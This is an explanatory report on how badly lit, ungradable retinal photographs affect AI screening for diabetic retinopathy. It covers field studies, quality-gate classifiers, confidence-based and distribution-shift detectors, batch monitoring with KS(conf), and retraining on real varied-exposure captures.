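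## What happens in screening clinics when photographs are badly lit?

Badly lit photographs often go ungraded in clinics. The software may reject the photograph, and staff may retake it, widen the pupil with eye drops or send the patient to a specialist. Depending on the programme, between about one in 13 and one in four people ended up without a usable photograph. Published accuracy figures often leave these people out, so they can overstate how well a system works for patients.

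### From the camera to a result

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with undiagnosed diabetic retinopathy has her retina photographed in a bright clinic room. The light has narrowed her pupils, and the photograph comes out too dark. Because the camera supplies its own flash, room light affects the photograph mainly by changing the size of her pupils.

The easiest response is to take another picture. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Liberia that immediately labelled each photograph "sufficient" or "insufficient". If a photograph was insufficient, the operator made up to two more attempts. Each picture usually took less than a minute, so trying again adds little time, but a second attempt in the same bright room can fail for the same reason as the first.

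Eye drops work better. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* reports on 700 people with diabetes whom two physicians photographed with a handheld camera. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* gives these results before and after the drops:

| | Without drops (%) | With drops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one eye ungradable for either physician | 31.0 | 11.4 |
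| Both eyes ungradable for both physicians | 12.0 | 1.1 |

Pupil-dilating drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for hours, so many programmes try to manage without them. They also can't clear a cataract. Even the reference examination was impossible in 40 eyes, 37 of which had advanced cataracts.

In Scotland's national programme, staff take one photograph of each eye, using drops if necessary. If the photograph is still ungradable, an examiner looks into the eye with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012, *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*). The US Indian Health Service instead refers everyone with an ungradable result for a conventional examination with drops (Bursell, Fonda and colleagues, 2018, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*).

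A referral helps only if the patient goes, and in Liberia 218 of the 739 people referred to the eye clinic (29.5%) did. Those referrals were for many eye problems as well as bad photographs, so attendance after an ungradable result alone may have been different. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered automated screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider.

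The worst outcome for the woman in the example is a wrong grade. The software accepts the dark photograph, misses the faint haemorrhages, and reports no referable disease. She goes home reassured, with no reason to come back before her next screening. Researchers evaluated one arrangement in England in which human graders check every case the software flags and a random 10% of those it clears. Under that arrangement, her case would have a 90% chance of getting no human check, and a grader who did check it would see the same dark photograph.

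A needless referral costs a patient a fare and perhaps a day's wages, while a missed case of proliferative disease can blind a patient within two years. That is a strong reason to reject doubtful photographs, but less so if few patients whose photographs are rejected go on to see a specialist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of people attend after hearing that their photograph was unclear, and 60% attend after hearing that it shows disease. Of 100 patients with disease and poor photographs, rejecting every photograph would get 30 to a specialist. Software that graded the photographs and caught 80% of the disease would get 48 there (0.8 × 60). If it caught only 40%, it would get 24 there, and rejection would be better. How strictly a clinic should reject photographs therefore depends on its patients' attendance as well as on the software.

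### How often there is no usable photograph

| Programme | What the figure counts | Ungradable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes | People | 7.6 |
| US Indian Health Service | People | 13.7 |
| Liberia | People | 24.6 |
| Liberia | Photographs | 26.7 |
| China, several centres | Photographs | 23.6 |
| Thailand, 11 clinics | Photographs | More than 20 |

Sam and colleagues cite the Chinese figure from an earlier study. The first Liberian figure combines two groups that they count separately, as explained below. The Scottish figure is low partly because staff had already used drops where necessary, and partly because it excludes people with slit-lamp results on record. Programmes also define "gradable" differently. All of these figures count bad lighting together with blur, cataract and patient movement, so they set an upper limit on how often bad lighting causes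 failures at this stage.

Bursell and colleagues analysed 53,998 people whom the American programme photographed without pupil-dilating drops between 2011 and 2016. The ungradable share rose with age, as expected from the effects of age on the pupil and lens. It was 6.8% among those under 50, 11.4% in their fifties, 19.3% in their sixties and 31.8% among those 70 and over.

Ungradable results were also far more common with a conventional flash camera (18.8% of people) than with an ultrawide scanner, which sweeps a laser across the retina (2.7%). The programme introduced the scanners late and at only some of its sites, so the two groups differ in more than the machine, but those other differences are unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gap. In clinics east of the Mississippi the ungradable share was 21.0%, which Bursell and colleagues attribute to less experienced staff.

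### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google tested a retinopathy classifier in Thai clinics from late 2018. Its researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). They describe a tension between the photograph quality the model needed and the quality that clinics with limited resources could produce.

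Thailand had good reason to try the software. The country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for reading. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and Beede and colleagues report that results came back one to two weeks later. According to the article, the whole process could take up to ten weeks. The software could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes.

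The system often gave no grade because its developers had built in a quality gate, a step that rejects photographs too poor to grade. The article reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%, which probably reflects differences between clinics. Nurses were working quickly, often in poor light. A second press account, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, also lists variable lighting as a cause, but neither account says how many of the rejections were due to lighting.

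No one could have predicted this from an earlier test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 gradable photographs from Thailand's national programme. That is a reasonable way to measure grading skill, but it leaves out every picture that a quality check should reject.

Clinic staff told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Rejections frustrated nurses, particularly when they thought the picture showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that worry about the cost and travel of referrals led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study. Poor lighting can therefore reduce the number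 of people screened, an effect that measures of the software's accuracy don't capture.

The nurses' impression of a rejected photograph is weak evidence that the rejection was a mistake. They may often have been right that an eye was healthy, because most people who attend screening don't need referral, but a dark photograph can make a diseased eye look healthy. Nurses also told the researchers that they could often recognise an abnormal retina without knowing how severe the disease was.

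Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that Google's team responded to the rejections by amending the study's rules. Eye specialists would review ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records, instead of every such patient being referred automatically. A specialist may be able to read a photograph with one dark corner, or see from the records that the patient needs an appointment anyway. This spares some patients the journey but takes up specialists' time, and Thailand has too few specialists.

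Besides poor lighting, clinics could be held up by slow internet, because the software ran on remote computers. At one clinic, a slow connection limited staff to ten patients in the first two hours. Some nurses still wanted to learn from the software's grades, and others hoped it would convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' own readings.

### The prospective study of 7,651 patients

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the software's accuracy in Thai primary care. Nine sites used it between December 2018 and March 2020, and 7,651 patients were eligible for analysis. Regional retina specialists re-read every photograph as a safety measure, and another panel of specialists set the reference grades. The table gives the results for vision-threatening retinopathy, a narrower category than referable disease.

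| | Software (%) | Regional specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Sensitivity | 91.4 | 84.8 |
| Specificity | 95.4 | 95.5 |

The software missed fewer cases than the regional specialists and had almost the same rate of false alarms. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). This is good evidence that the software can match specialists outside the laboratory.

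The 94.7% accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way. If the panel had provided reference grades for all 7,651 patients, the margin would have been about 0.5 points, so it probably graded a sample of roughly a thousand. That is still a respectable size, but it would mean that the accuracy figure is based on far fewer patients than the study's total.

These results are compatible with the rejection rate in the clinics because the two studies measured different things. Beede and colleagues looked at whether nurses and patients got an answer and what they did when they didn't, while Raumviboonsuk and colleagues looked at whether the software and the specialists reached the right diagnosis. If the software rejects 200 of 1,000 photographs and grades the other 800 with 94.7% accuracy, it gives a correct answer for about 758 of the 1,000.

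The sites in the prospective study referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but only some of these referrals were due to bad photographs, because the total combines retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight and ungradable images. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. Specialists re-read every photograph, which helped protect patients from wrong grades, but a clinic might not keep this check once the software was in routine use.

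### How leaving people out raises the accuracy

In an invented example, a programme screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable disease. The photographs of 200 people are ungradable, and 30 of those people have the disease. Among the other 800, the software finds 63 of the 70 people with disease and clears 657 of the 730 without it, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The table shows the results of counting the 200 people with ungradable photographs in different ways, if everyone with a positive result attends the specialist.

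| Treatment of the 200 people | People with disease who reach a specialist | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 63 of 70 | 90 |
| Sent home | 63 of 100 | 63 |
| Referred, and all attend | 93 of 100 | 93 |
| Referred, and 30% attend | 72 of 100 | 72 |

Only the first row, which studies usually report, depends on the software alone. Referring everyone with a bad photograph restores sensitivity if they all attend, but it adds 170 unnecessary referrals to the existing 73, which lowers specificity from 90% to 73%.

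In the Liberian study, Sam and colleagues enrolled 1,612 people at a general outpatient department and removed 23 who were under 18. They excluded another 232 because eye conditions, mostly dense cataract, prevented an adequate photograph despite repeated attempts. Of the remaining 1,357 people, 159 had no gradable eye, which left 1,198 for the accuracy analysis.

In the study, 1,198 of 1,357 participants (88.3%) had at least one gradable eye. That is 75.4% of the 1,589 adults whom staff tried to photograph, so nearly a quarter left without a usable retinal photograph.

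Among people with a gradable eye, the software found 10 of the 11 with referable disease, a sensitivity of 90.9%, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 1,187 others. Because there were only 11 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58.7% to 100%. Sam and colleagues cite a test of the same camera and software in Dominica that found a sensitivity of 77.5% to 80.4%. That is within this range, so the software's sensitivity may not differ between the two countries.

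Ungradable photographs were much more common among the people retinal screening is meant for. Of the 80 participants who knew they had diabetes (not counting any among the 232 excluded earlier), 28, or 35%, had no gradable eye. Eight of the other 52 had referable disease. If referable disease was equally common among the 28, about four of them had it too, and the software found 10 of roughly 15 cases, or two-thirds. This rough estimate is closer to what a health ministry needs to know than the 90.9% figure is.

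Among the 218 people who attended the eye clinic, doctors examining the retina through dilated pupils found referable disease in at least one person whose photograph was ungradable. Sam and colleagues say that their accuracy figures describe people with a gradable eye, not the complete screening pathway.

Another weakness of the study, which matters particularly for lighting, is that its human graders set the reference from the same photographs the software analysed. If a picture is dark enough to hide a haemorrhage but still passes as gradable, both will classify the eye as healthy, and their shared mistake will count as a correct answer. Only an independent examination can expose this. The eye clinic's examinations found no referable disease that the graders had missed in a gradable photograph, which is mildly reassuring, but more than two-thirds of the people referred never attended.

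Zhelev, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, reviewed 43 studies of 19 systems. Only five of the studies were independent of the system's maker. The reviewers judged only 11 of the 43 to be at low risk of bias in how they selected patients, and listed the exclusion of low-quality images and of technical failures among the main problems. The studies reported high accuracy at detecting ungradable images, but analysed and reported those images inconsistently.

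### What later screening found in Scotland

How much disease lies behind ungradable photographs decides whether all those referrals are worthwhile. Looker and colleagues followed 47,090 people in Scotland who had recently been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and had attended screening. For 3,567 of them, the first photographs were ungradable and no slit-lamp result was on record. The next screening found:

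| Result at next screening | People | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 2,198 | 61.6 |
| Some retinopathy | 356 | 10.0 |
| Still ungradable | 1,013 | 28.4 |

Most of these 3,567 people showed no retinopathy when they were photographed again. Among the 2,554 who received a grade the second time, 13.9% had retinopathy, compared with 19.3% of everyone with a gradable result at first screening. Most of those cases were probably mild. About one in ten people with retinopathy at first screening had a referable form, and if the same proportion held here, only about 36 of the 3,567 would have needed a specialist for disease found at the next screening.

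The people who stayed ungradable are the main uncertainty. If none of them had retinopathy, the rate in the whole group would be 10.0%, and if all of them did, it would be 38.4%. People with ungradable first images were 72 on average, so many may have had cataracts, which would spoil the second photograph as well as the first. (Looker and colleagues calculate that counting every persistently ungradable case as disease would raise the overall rate of retinopathy from 19.3% to 19.9%. Their own counts give 20.8%, which is still a small change.)

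The Scottish result supports the Thai nurses' complaint that many referrals for bad photographs are unnecessary. It also supports repeating the photograph with drops before sending the patient to hospital. But it doesn't transfer directly to Thailand or Liberia, because everyone in the Scottish study had been diagnosed recently, and both retinopathy and ungradable photographs become more common the longer a person has diabetes. In the Indian Health Service data, the ungradable share was 8.1% in the first year after diagnosis and 19.9% after more than ten years. A bad photograph is therefore more likely to hide serious disease in a population with long-standing or untreated diabetes. The Liberian figures also suggest this. Of the 52 people there with known diabetes and a gradable eye, 8 (15%) had referable disease, compared with 1.9% of the Scottish group.

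### What regulators and programmes ask for

Regulators have mostly asked for evidence of accuracy. When Google began its Thai trial, it had a CE mark, the European approval that Thailand accepts, but not clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that neither the European nor the US rules explicitly required a system to improve patient outcomes. A system could meet both sets of rules and still reject a fifth of a clinic's photographs.

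The FDA has cleared three systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and Aeye-DS. Retinal Physician reports that the first was cleared in 2018, after a trial of 900 primary care patients in which it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. EyeArt, cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.5%.

Those trials used eye drops to deal with bad photographs, which many clinics don't do. According to Zhelev and colleagues, 23.6% of participants in the 2018 trial had drops, and the EyeArt trial used them whenever the first photographs were ungradable. A clinic that uses the software without drops can expect more rejections than the trials had. A buyer can't tell from the sensitivity how the system would perform in a bright room without drops unless they also know how many participants received a grade and how many of those needed drops.

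Approval of a camera is also separate from approval of the software that grades its pictures. For the system in Liberia, Sam and colleagues list an FDA clearance for the camera, European certification for the grading software, and a registration in Singapore for the software's retinopathy function. A clinic has to check both the camera and the software, because software that works well with one camera's lighting may not work as well with another's.

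Screening systems with European certification (the CE mark) vary in performance. An independent test described in Retinal Physician ran eight of them on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, so at least one system fell short of the 85% that England requires its human graders to exceed. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits by people with no retinopathy. English programmes routinely use pupil-dilating drops, so these photographs were better than many clinics elsewhere can take. A comparison of seven algorithms on American veterans found a wider spread in sensitivity, from 51.0% to 85.9%.

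Performance can also change after approval, for example when a clinic moves its camera to a brighter room. England's proposed 10% check of cleared cases would help monitor this. If a lighting fault caused 20 missed cases, the check would include at least one of them about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The graders might still miss it, since they would see the same badly lit photograph. Counting rejected photographs at each clinic would probably give an earlier warning, provided that the software can detect bad exposure.

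## Can a system tell that an image is too dark or too bright to judge?

Software can recognise most photographs that a person would call ungradable, but it is harder to recognise those that a network will misread. The two groups overlap less than one might expect. Researchers have tried quality gates trained on human labels, scores from the classifier itself, and statistical checks on whole batches of photographs.

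### Gates that learn from human graders

A quality gate is usually a second classifier, trained on labels for quality instead of disease. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for a house-to-house screening project in India, where field workers used handheld cameras without pupil-dilating drops. A photograph was gradable if the whole optic disc was in view, less than half of the image was blurred, and less than half was hidden, overexposed or underexposed.

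One ophthalmologist rejected 825 of 3,261 photographs (25.3%) under these rules, and a second rejected 759 (23.3%). The totals are close, but the second accepted 281 of the photographs that the first had rejected. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two ophthalmologists agreed on 84.8% of the photographs. Two people rejecting photographs at random at the same rates would agree on 63.2%, so kappa is 0.216/0.368, or 0.59. When they regraded some of the photographs a week later, each agreed with their own earlier labels more closely (kappas of 0.78 and 0.94). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the two using different thresholds for rejecting a photograph.

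The network gives each photograph a score and accepts those above a threshold. Its AUC was 0.93, measured against the first ophthalmologist's labels. The table shows three thresholds, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Threshold | Ungradable photographs rejected (%) | Gradable photographs rejected (%) | All photographs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 92.0 | 22.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.23 | 83.2 | 11.0 | 29.2 |
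| 0.15 | 77.6 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Second ophthalmologist | 65.9 | 8.8 | 23.3 |

(The paper's text gives 88% for the middle threshold, but its counts, 686 of 825, give 83%.)

At the lowest threshold, the network agreed with the first ophthalmologist more than the second ophthalmologist did. But it was probably trained on the first ophthalmologist's labels, so it may have picked up that person's habits. The study also excluded eyes that earlier graders had disagreed about, which removed some of the hardest cases, and it didn't test the gate on photographs from another project.

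The AUC doesn't measure how well the gate detects bad exposure in particular, because each photograph had one label covering every kind of fault and the ophthalmologists didn't record their reasons. They recalled that obscured views were the most common problem, followed by blur.

Fu, Wang and colleagues made EyeQ, the largest public set of quality labels, from 28,792 EyePACS photographs (*Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*, 2019). Two experts sorted the photographs into "good", "usable" and "reject", and the team discarded those with ambiguous labels. An unevenly lit photograph is usable if more than 80% of the retina is readable. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment of Fundus Photographs* (2023) describes the same threshold as applying to every fault, with at most 20% of the retina affected. A shadow over 30% of the retina would therefore pass the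 Indian project's rule but fail EyeQ's, so a gate trained on one set of labels can't simply replace a gate trained on the other.

Fu and colleagues' gate combines three ways of encoding colour, one of which stores lightness separately. They report an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same type of network using ordinary red, green and blue values. These figures probably average the accuracy on three yes-or-no questions, one for each grade. Misgrading a photograph makes two of the three answers wrong, so an average of 91.8% would mean that about 88% of photographs received the right grade.

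Later work has addressed exposure more directly. *A Dark and Bright Channel Prior Guided Deep Network* (2020) guides a gate with two maps of the image, a dark channel and a bright channel, and tests the gate on EyeQ. The dark channel holds the lowest colour value in the small area around each pixel, and the bright channel holds the highest, so overexposure raises the dark channel and underexposure lowers the bright one. *Acquire Precise and Comparable Fundus Image Quality Score* (2024) introduces 2,246 photographs, some too dark or unevenly lit, each with one of three grades and an average human rating from 0 to 100. A gate trained on such ratings would let a clinic choose its own cut-off.

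### Do people and networks fail on the same photographs?

Fu and colleagues also trained three networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, using EyePACS photographs of every quality, and measured their accuracy for each quality grade.

| Network | Good (%) | Usable (%) | Reject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 90.2 |

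Accuracy was only 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points lower on photographs that experts had rejected than on good ones. These figures suggest that automated diagnosis depends only weakly on image quality, at least for networks trained on some poor photographs, although Fu and colleagues conclude that it depends heavily on quality.

The test may understate the problem. The paper doesn't report sensitivity, but only about 30% of the photographs show retinopathy, so a fall of 1.5 points in accuracy could mean a fall of about five points in sensitivity. As in the Liberian study, people also labeled the disease from the same photographs, so lesions that both they and the network missed don't count as errors.

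Quality and disease are also related. Combining the paper's training and test counts gives the following.

| Quality | Photographs | Referable disease (%) | Proliferative disease (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 16,817 | 17.4 | 0.6 |
| Usable | 6,435 | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| Reject | 5,540 | 27.8 | 6.4 |

The rejected photographs include 353 of the 648 labelled as proliferative, the most dangerous grade, probably in part because bleeding into the gel of the eye clouds the view. EyeQ's standard also covers eye disease in general, so it rejects a photograph that hides the optic disc or macula even if retinopathy is plain elsewhere. A gate trained on EyeQ would therefore withhold an automatic grade from many of the patients who most need a specialist. In such a population, a rejected photograph is itself a reason for an examination, although the newly diagnosed patients in Scotland showed no such pattern.

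People can also accept photographs that a network misclassifies. In three of the lighting conditions they tested with prints, Baek and colleagues compared photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence to ones taken under auto-exposure or at a setting that suits people. The network was right on 64% to 67% of the high-confidence photographs and 20% to 49% of the others. Many of the high-confidence photographs looked too dark or too bright for people to make out detail, though Baek and colleagues judged this from examples and did not test viewers. Still, a gate trained only on human opinion could reject photographs that this network classifies correctly and pass ones that it gets wrong.

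### Confidence as a warning

The classifier's own output provides a check that needs no quality labels. Its last layer gives each category i a score l_i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of category i = e^(l_i) / (e^(l_1) + e^(l_2) + …)

The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax score, or confidence. For three categories with scores of 4, 2 and 1, it is 0.84.

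Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how well a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On small photographs in ten categories, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. With 100 categories, the figure was 87%. But confidence can't be read as the probability of being right. The wrong answers in the ten-category test had an average confidence of 80%, and a network trained on handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence on random noise. A clinic could use confidence to decide which photographs to check first, but it shouldn't assume that 90% confidence means a 90% chance of being right.

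Exposure can change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. In the bias-free networks that Geng and colleagues trained, halving every pixel value also halves every category score. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, so the same category still scores highest, but confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Doubling the original pixel values, if nothing clips, raises confidence to 0.98, although the picture contains no new evidence. Networks with biases won't follow this rule exactly, but it shows why a fixed confidence threshold could be stricter on dark photographs than on bright ones.

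### Scores for unfamiliar pictures

Newer detectors try to recognise pictures unlike those in the training set. One of the best known is ViM, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, designed to combine the category scores with the features, the list of numbers from which the last layer calculates those scores. ViM first finds the main directions in which the features of training images vary. For a new picture, it measures the length r of the part of the features that lies outside those directions, called the residual. It then multiplies r by a constant α, treats the result as the score of an extra "unfamiliar" category, and calculates that category's probability:

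ViM score = e^(αr) / (e^(l_1) + e^(l_2) + … + e^(αr))

The constant α scales the extra score so that its average on training images matches that of the highest category score. A high ViM score marks a picture as unfamiliar.

Researchers disagree about whether a dark photograph of a familiar object should count as unfamiliar. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes one group that wanted detectors to flag all such pictures and another that wanted classifiers to classify them correctly. Baek and colleagues used a more practical rule for ImageNet-ES, their set of photographs of a screen. They judged a detector by whether it accepted the pictures the classifier got right and rejected those it got wrong, whatever the cause.

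By this rule, confidence, the older method, did better than ViM. With EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, while ViM's scores for the two groups overlapped heavily. At the camera settings where accuracy was close to zero, ViM tended to classify the pictures as familiar. However, on five collections of images showing objects from unknown classes, ViM did better than confidence and the three other methods tested. Baek and colleagues later found the same weakness in ViM and three other detectors with three classifiers, so they use confidence to choose camera settings. They warn that confidence can still be misleading when a model is overconfident.

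Baek and colleagues attribute ViM's errors to its failure to recognise unfamiliar features in the altered photographs. The formula suggests a more specific reason, which a made-up example can show. The example has three categories and no biases, and it assumes that a badly faded picture produces features a quarter as strong as usual.

| Picture | Category scores | αr | Confidence | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
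| Known object, well exposed | 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Unknown object, well exposed | 4, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Known object, badly faded | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

An unknown object has features in unusual directions, so its residual is large and ViM flags it even when the classifier's confidence is high. Fading weakens all the features without changing their direction. The residual and the category scores shrink together, so the ViM score hardly changes, while confidence falls sharply. Real exposure errors also add noise and clipping, so this can explain only part of the result.

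Changed conditions also make such detectors worse at their intended job, spotting pictures of unknown classes. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions at full strength to pictures of known and unknown classes. Detectors that rely on statistics from the training set, including ViM, fell to an AUC of around 0.5, no better than chance. Their own method keeps one running average of the features of apparently known pictures and another for apparently unknown ones. Because both averages shift as conditions change, the method raised the AUC on ImageNet by at least nine points over earlier methods. But most of its tests used equal numbers of known and unknown pictures, whereas a screening clinic mostly photographs retinas and needs to know which of them the network will misgrade.

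### Where to set the threshold

A stricter threshold prevents some cases of disease from being missed but also rejects more photographs that the network would have graded correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic takes 1,000 photographs and 100 of them show referable disease.

| Photographs | Number | With disease | Disease the network finds | Disease missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
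| Clear | 700 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Slightly dark | 200 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Very dark | 100 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

If the gate accepts everything, the network misses 17 cases. Rejecting the very dark photographs cuts this to 8, at a cost of 100 rejections, or about 11 for each miss prevented. Rejecting the slightly dark ones too leaves only 3, but the extra 200 rejections prevent 5 more misses, or 40 for each. The best choice depends on how the programme values the two outcomes:

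reject a photograph if its risk of a missed case > harm of a rejection / harm of a missed case

The risk of a missed case is 9% for a very dark photograph and 2.5% for a slightly dark one. If the clinic considers one missed case as bad as 20 rejections, it should reject photographs with a risk above 5%, which means only the very dark ones. If it considers a missed case as bad as 50 rejections, the cut-off falls to 2%, and it should reject both groups. This assumes that patients with rejected photographs get an examination, which often doesn't happen.

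The network's sensitivity on accepted photographs rises from 83% with no gate to 91% and then 95%, although the network does not change. Comparing two systems therefore requires their rejection rates as well as their sensitivities.

The rule also works only if the score rises with the real risk. The risk score that Sulman and colleagues built for RETFound dropped when photographs were severely overexposed, so no threshold could reject the worst of them without also rejecting many better photographs. Software could catch some of these overexposed photographs more simply by counting the clipped pixels in the retinal area separately for each colour.

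### Monitoring a batch

A fault in a camera or a room affects many photographs, so it may show up in a batch even when no single picture looks suspicious. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, proposed a test that uses only the classifier's confidence. When staff install the system, they run it on a set of photographs taken under normal conditions and store the confidences. Later, the software compares each new batch with that record. For every confidence level, it calculates the share of photographs below that level in the batch and in the record, and it takes the largest gap between the two. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the "KS" of the name. The alarm sounds if

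largest gap > √(ln(2/α) / (2m))

where m is the number of photographs in the batch and α is the accepted rate of false alarms. If α is 1%, about one normal batch in 100 sets off the alarm, and the limit is 0.163 for 100 photographs and 0.051 for 1,000. Suppose that 20% of the stored confidences are below 0.7, and that this is where the largest gap occurs. A batch of 100 in which 40% are below 0.7 has a gap of 0.20 and triggers the alarm. If only 30% are below 0.7, the gap is 0.10, which a batch of 100 would not reveal but a batch of 1,000 would.

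Checking the average confidence would be simpler, but it can fail. Sun and Lampert ran five ImageNet classifiers on pictures of animals from outside their categories. The classifiers were more confident than usual on bobcats, so a test for low average confidence never detected them. KS(conf) detected the bobcats and the ten other unfamiliar sources every time in batches of 1,000 images, because it responds to both rises and falls in confidence.

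To imitate underexposure, they multiplied stored pixel values by numbers from 1/2 down to 1/100. Four of the five networks gave high confidences less often even at 1/2, which is about 2.2 stops of underexposure by the approximate tone curve. The fifth, NASNetAlarge, tolerated much more. From NASNetAlarge's confidences, the test couldn't detect a factor of 1/2 and only rarely detected 1/3, or about 3.5 stops, though it detected larger changes reliably. To imitate overexposure, they moved every pixel part of the way towards white without clipping, and the results were similar. But at a factor of 1/2, this edit would change a lesion at 100 on retina at 120 to 178 on 188, which is closer to haze than to a flash that is too strong.

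NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five on normal photographs, so its steady confidence may mean that it still classified the darkened ones correctly. But Sun and Lampert didn't measure accuracy on the darkened photographs, and confidence can stay high when a network is wrong. When they replaced every pixel with random black or white, NASNetAlarge became more confident than on normal photographs and labelled every image "window screen".

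The main drawback for a clinic is delay, because at 20 photographs a day, a batch of 100 takes a working week and one of 1,000 takes ten weeks. A change in the patients, such as a day when most are elderly, could also set off an alarm. A clinic that records its normal confidences in a badly lit room will never get a warning about that room. Occasional faults are even harder to catch. If one photograph in 20 is too dark, those photographs can widen the gap by at most 0.05, which is just under the limit even for a batch of 1,000. Catching them would require checking each photograph as staff take it.

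## Which remedies restore accuracy?

Rejecting a bad photograph can prevent a wrong grade, but the patient still needs a correct one. Developers can try to provide it by training the network differently, correcting the stored image, adapting the network while it is in use, or taking a better photograph. In tests on everyday pictures, taking a better photograph recovered much more accuracy than retraining or adapting the same network. The evidence for retinal photographs is more limited, and much of it concerns how corrected photographs look rather than whether they are graded correctly.

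### Changing the training

The cheapest remedy is to brighten and darken the training photographs at random, so that the network learns to give the same answer at different exposures. To imitate a camera, the software should undo the tone curve before it changes the light. For a stored value p and a change of e stops, the approximate curve gives

new p = 255 × clip(2^e × (p/255)^2.2)^(1/2.2)

Reducing the light by one stop lowers a gamma-encoded pixel value of 120 to 88, not 60. Artificially darkened photographs also need added noise, because real underexposed photographs are noisier than darkened copies of well-exposed ones.

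Geng and colleagues showed that networks can learn to use very faint signals this way, but their pictures contained no added noise. Training with common software edits has done little to improve accuracy on real photographs. Baek and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-ES, their set of photographs of a screen taken at 27 camera settings. Adding random colour and tone changes during extra training raised its accuracy only from 49.6% to 50.4%. Those changes included inverting bright tones and reducing the number of tonal levels, which no exposure error does, so edits that imitate exposure errors more closely might help more.

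Exposure edits can also make training labels wrong. If the software brightens a photograph until its only microaneurysm is lost to clipping, the photograph keeps its grade 1 label, and the network learns to predict disease from a retina with no visible lesions. The edits should be limited so that a grader could still see the lesions.

Training on real photographs taken at varied settings worked better. Baek and colleagues replaced half of the training pictures with these, leaving out any too distorted to recognise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

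| Training pictures | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Half real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half real captures, with colour and tone edits | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training on the real captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points without lowering accuracy on the original pictures. Adding software edits slightly reduced the gain. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a similar result. They also found that accuracy on ImageNet-ES kept rising as the share of real captures in the training set increased.

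The retrained ResNet-50's 55.8% accuracy is still well below the 79.6% that DINOv2-g averages at the same settings, so the retrained model failed to use much of the information in the photographs. To retrain a model this way, a clinic would also need photographs from its own camera, ideally of the same eyes at several flash strengths, and collecting them takes patients' time.

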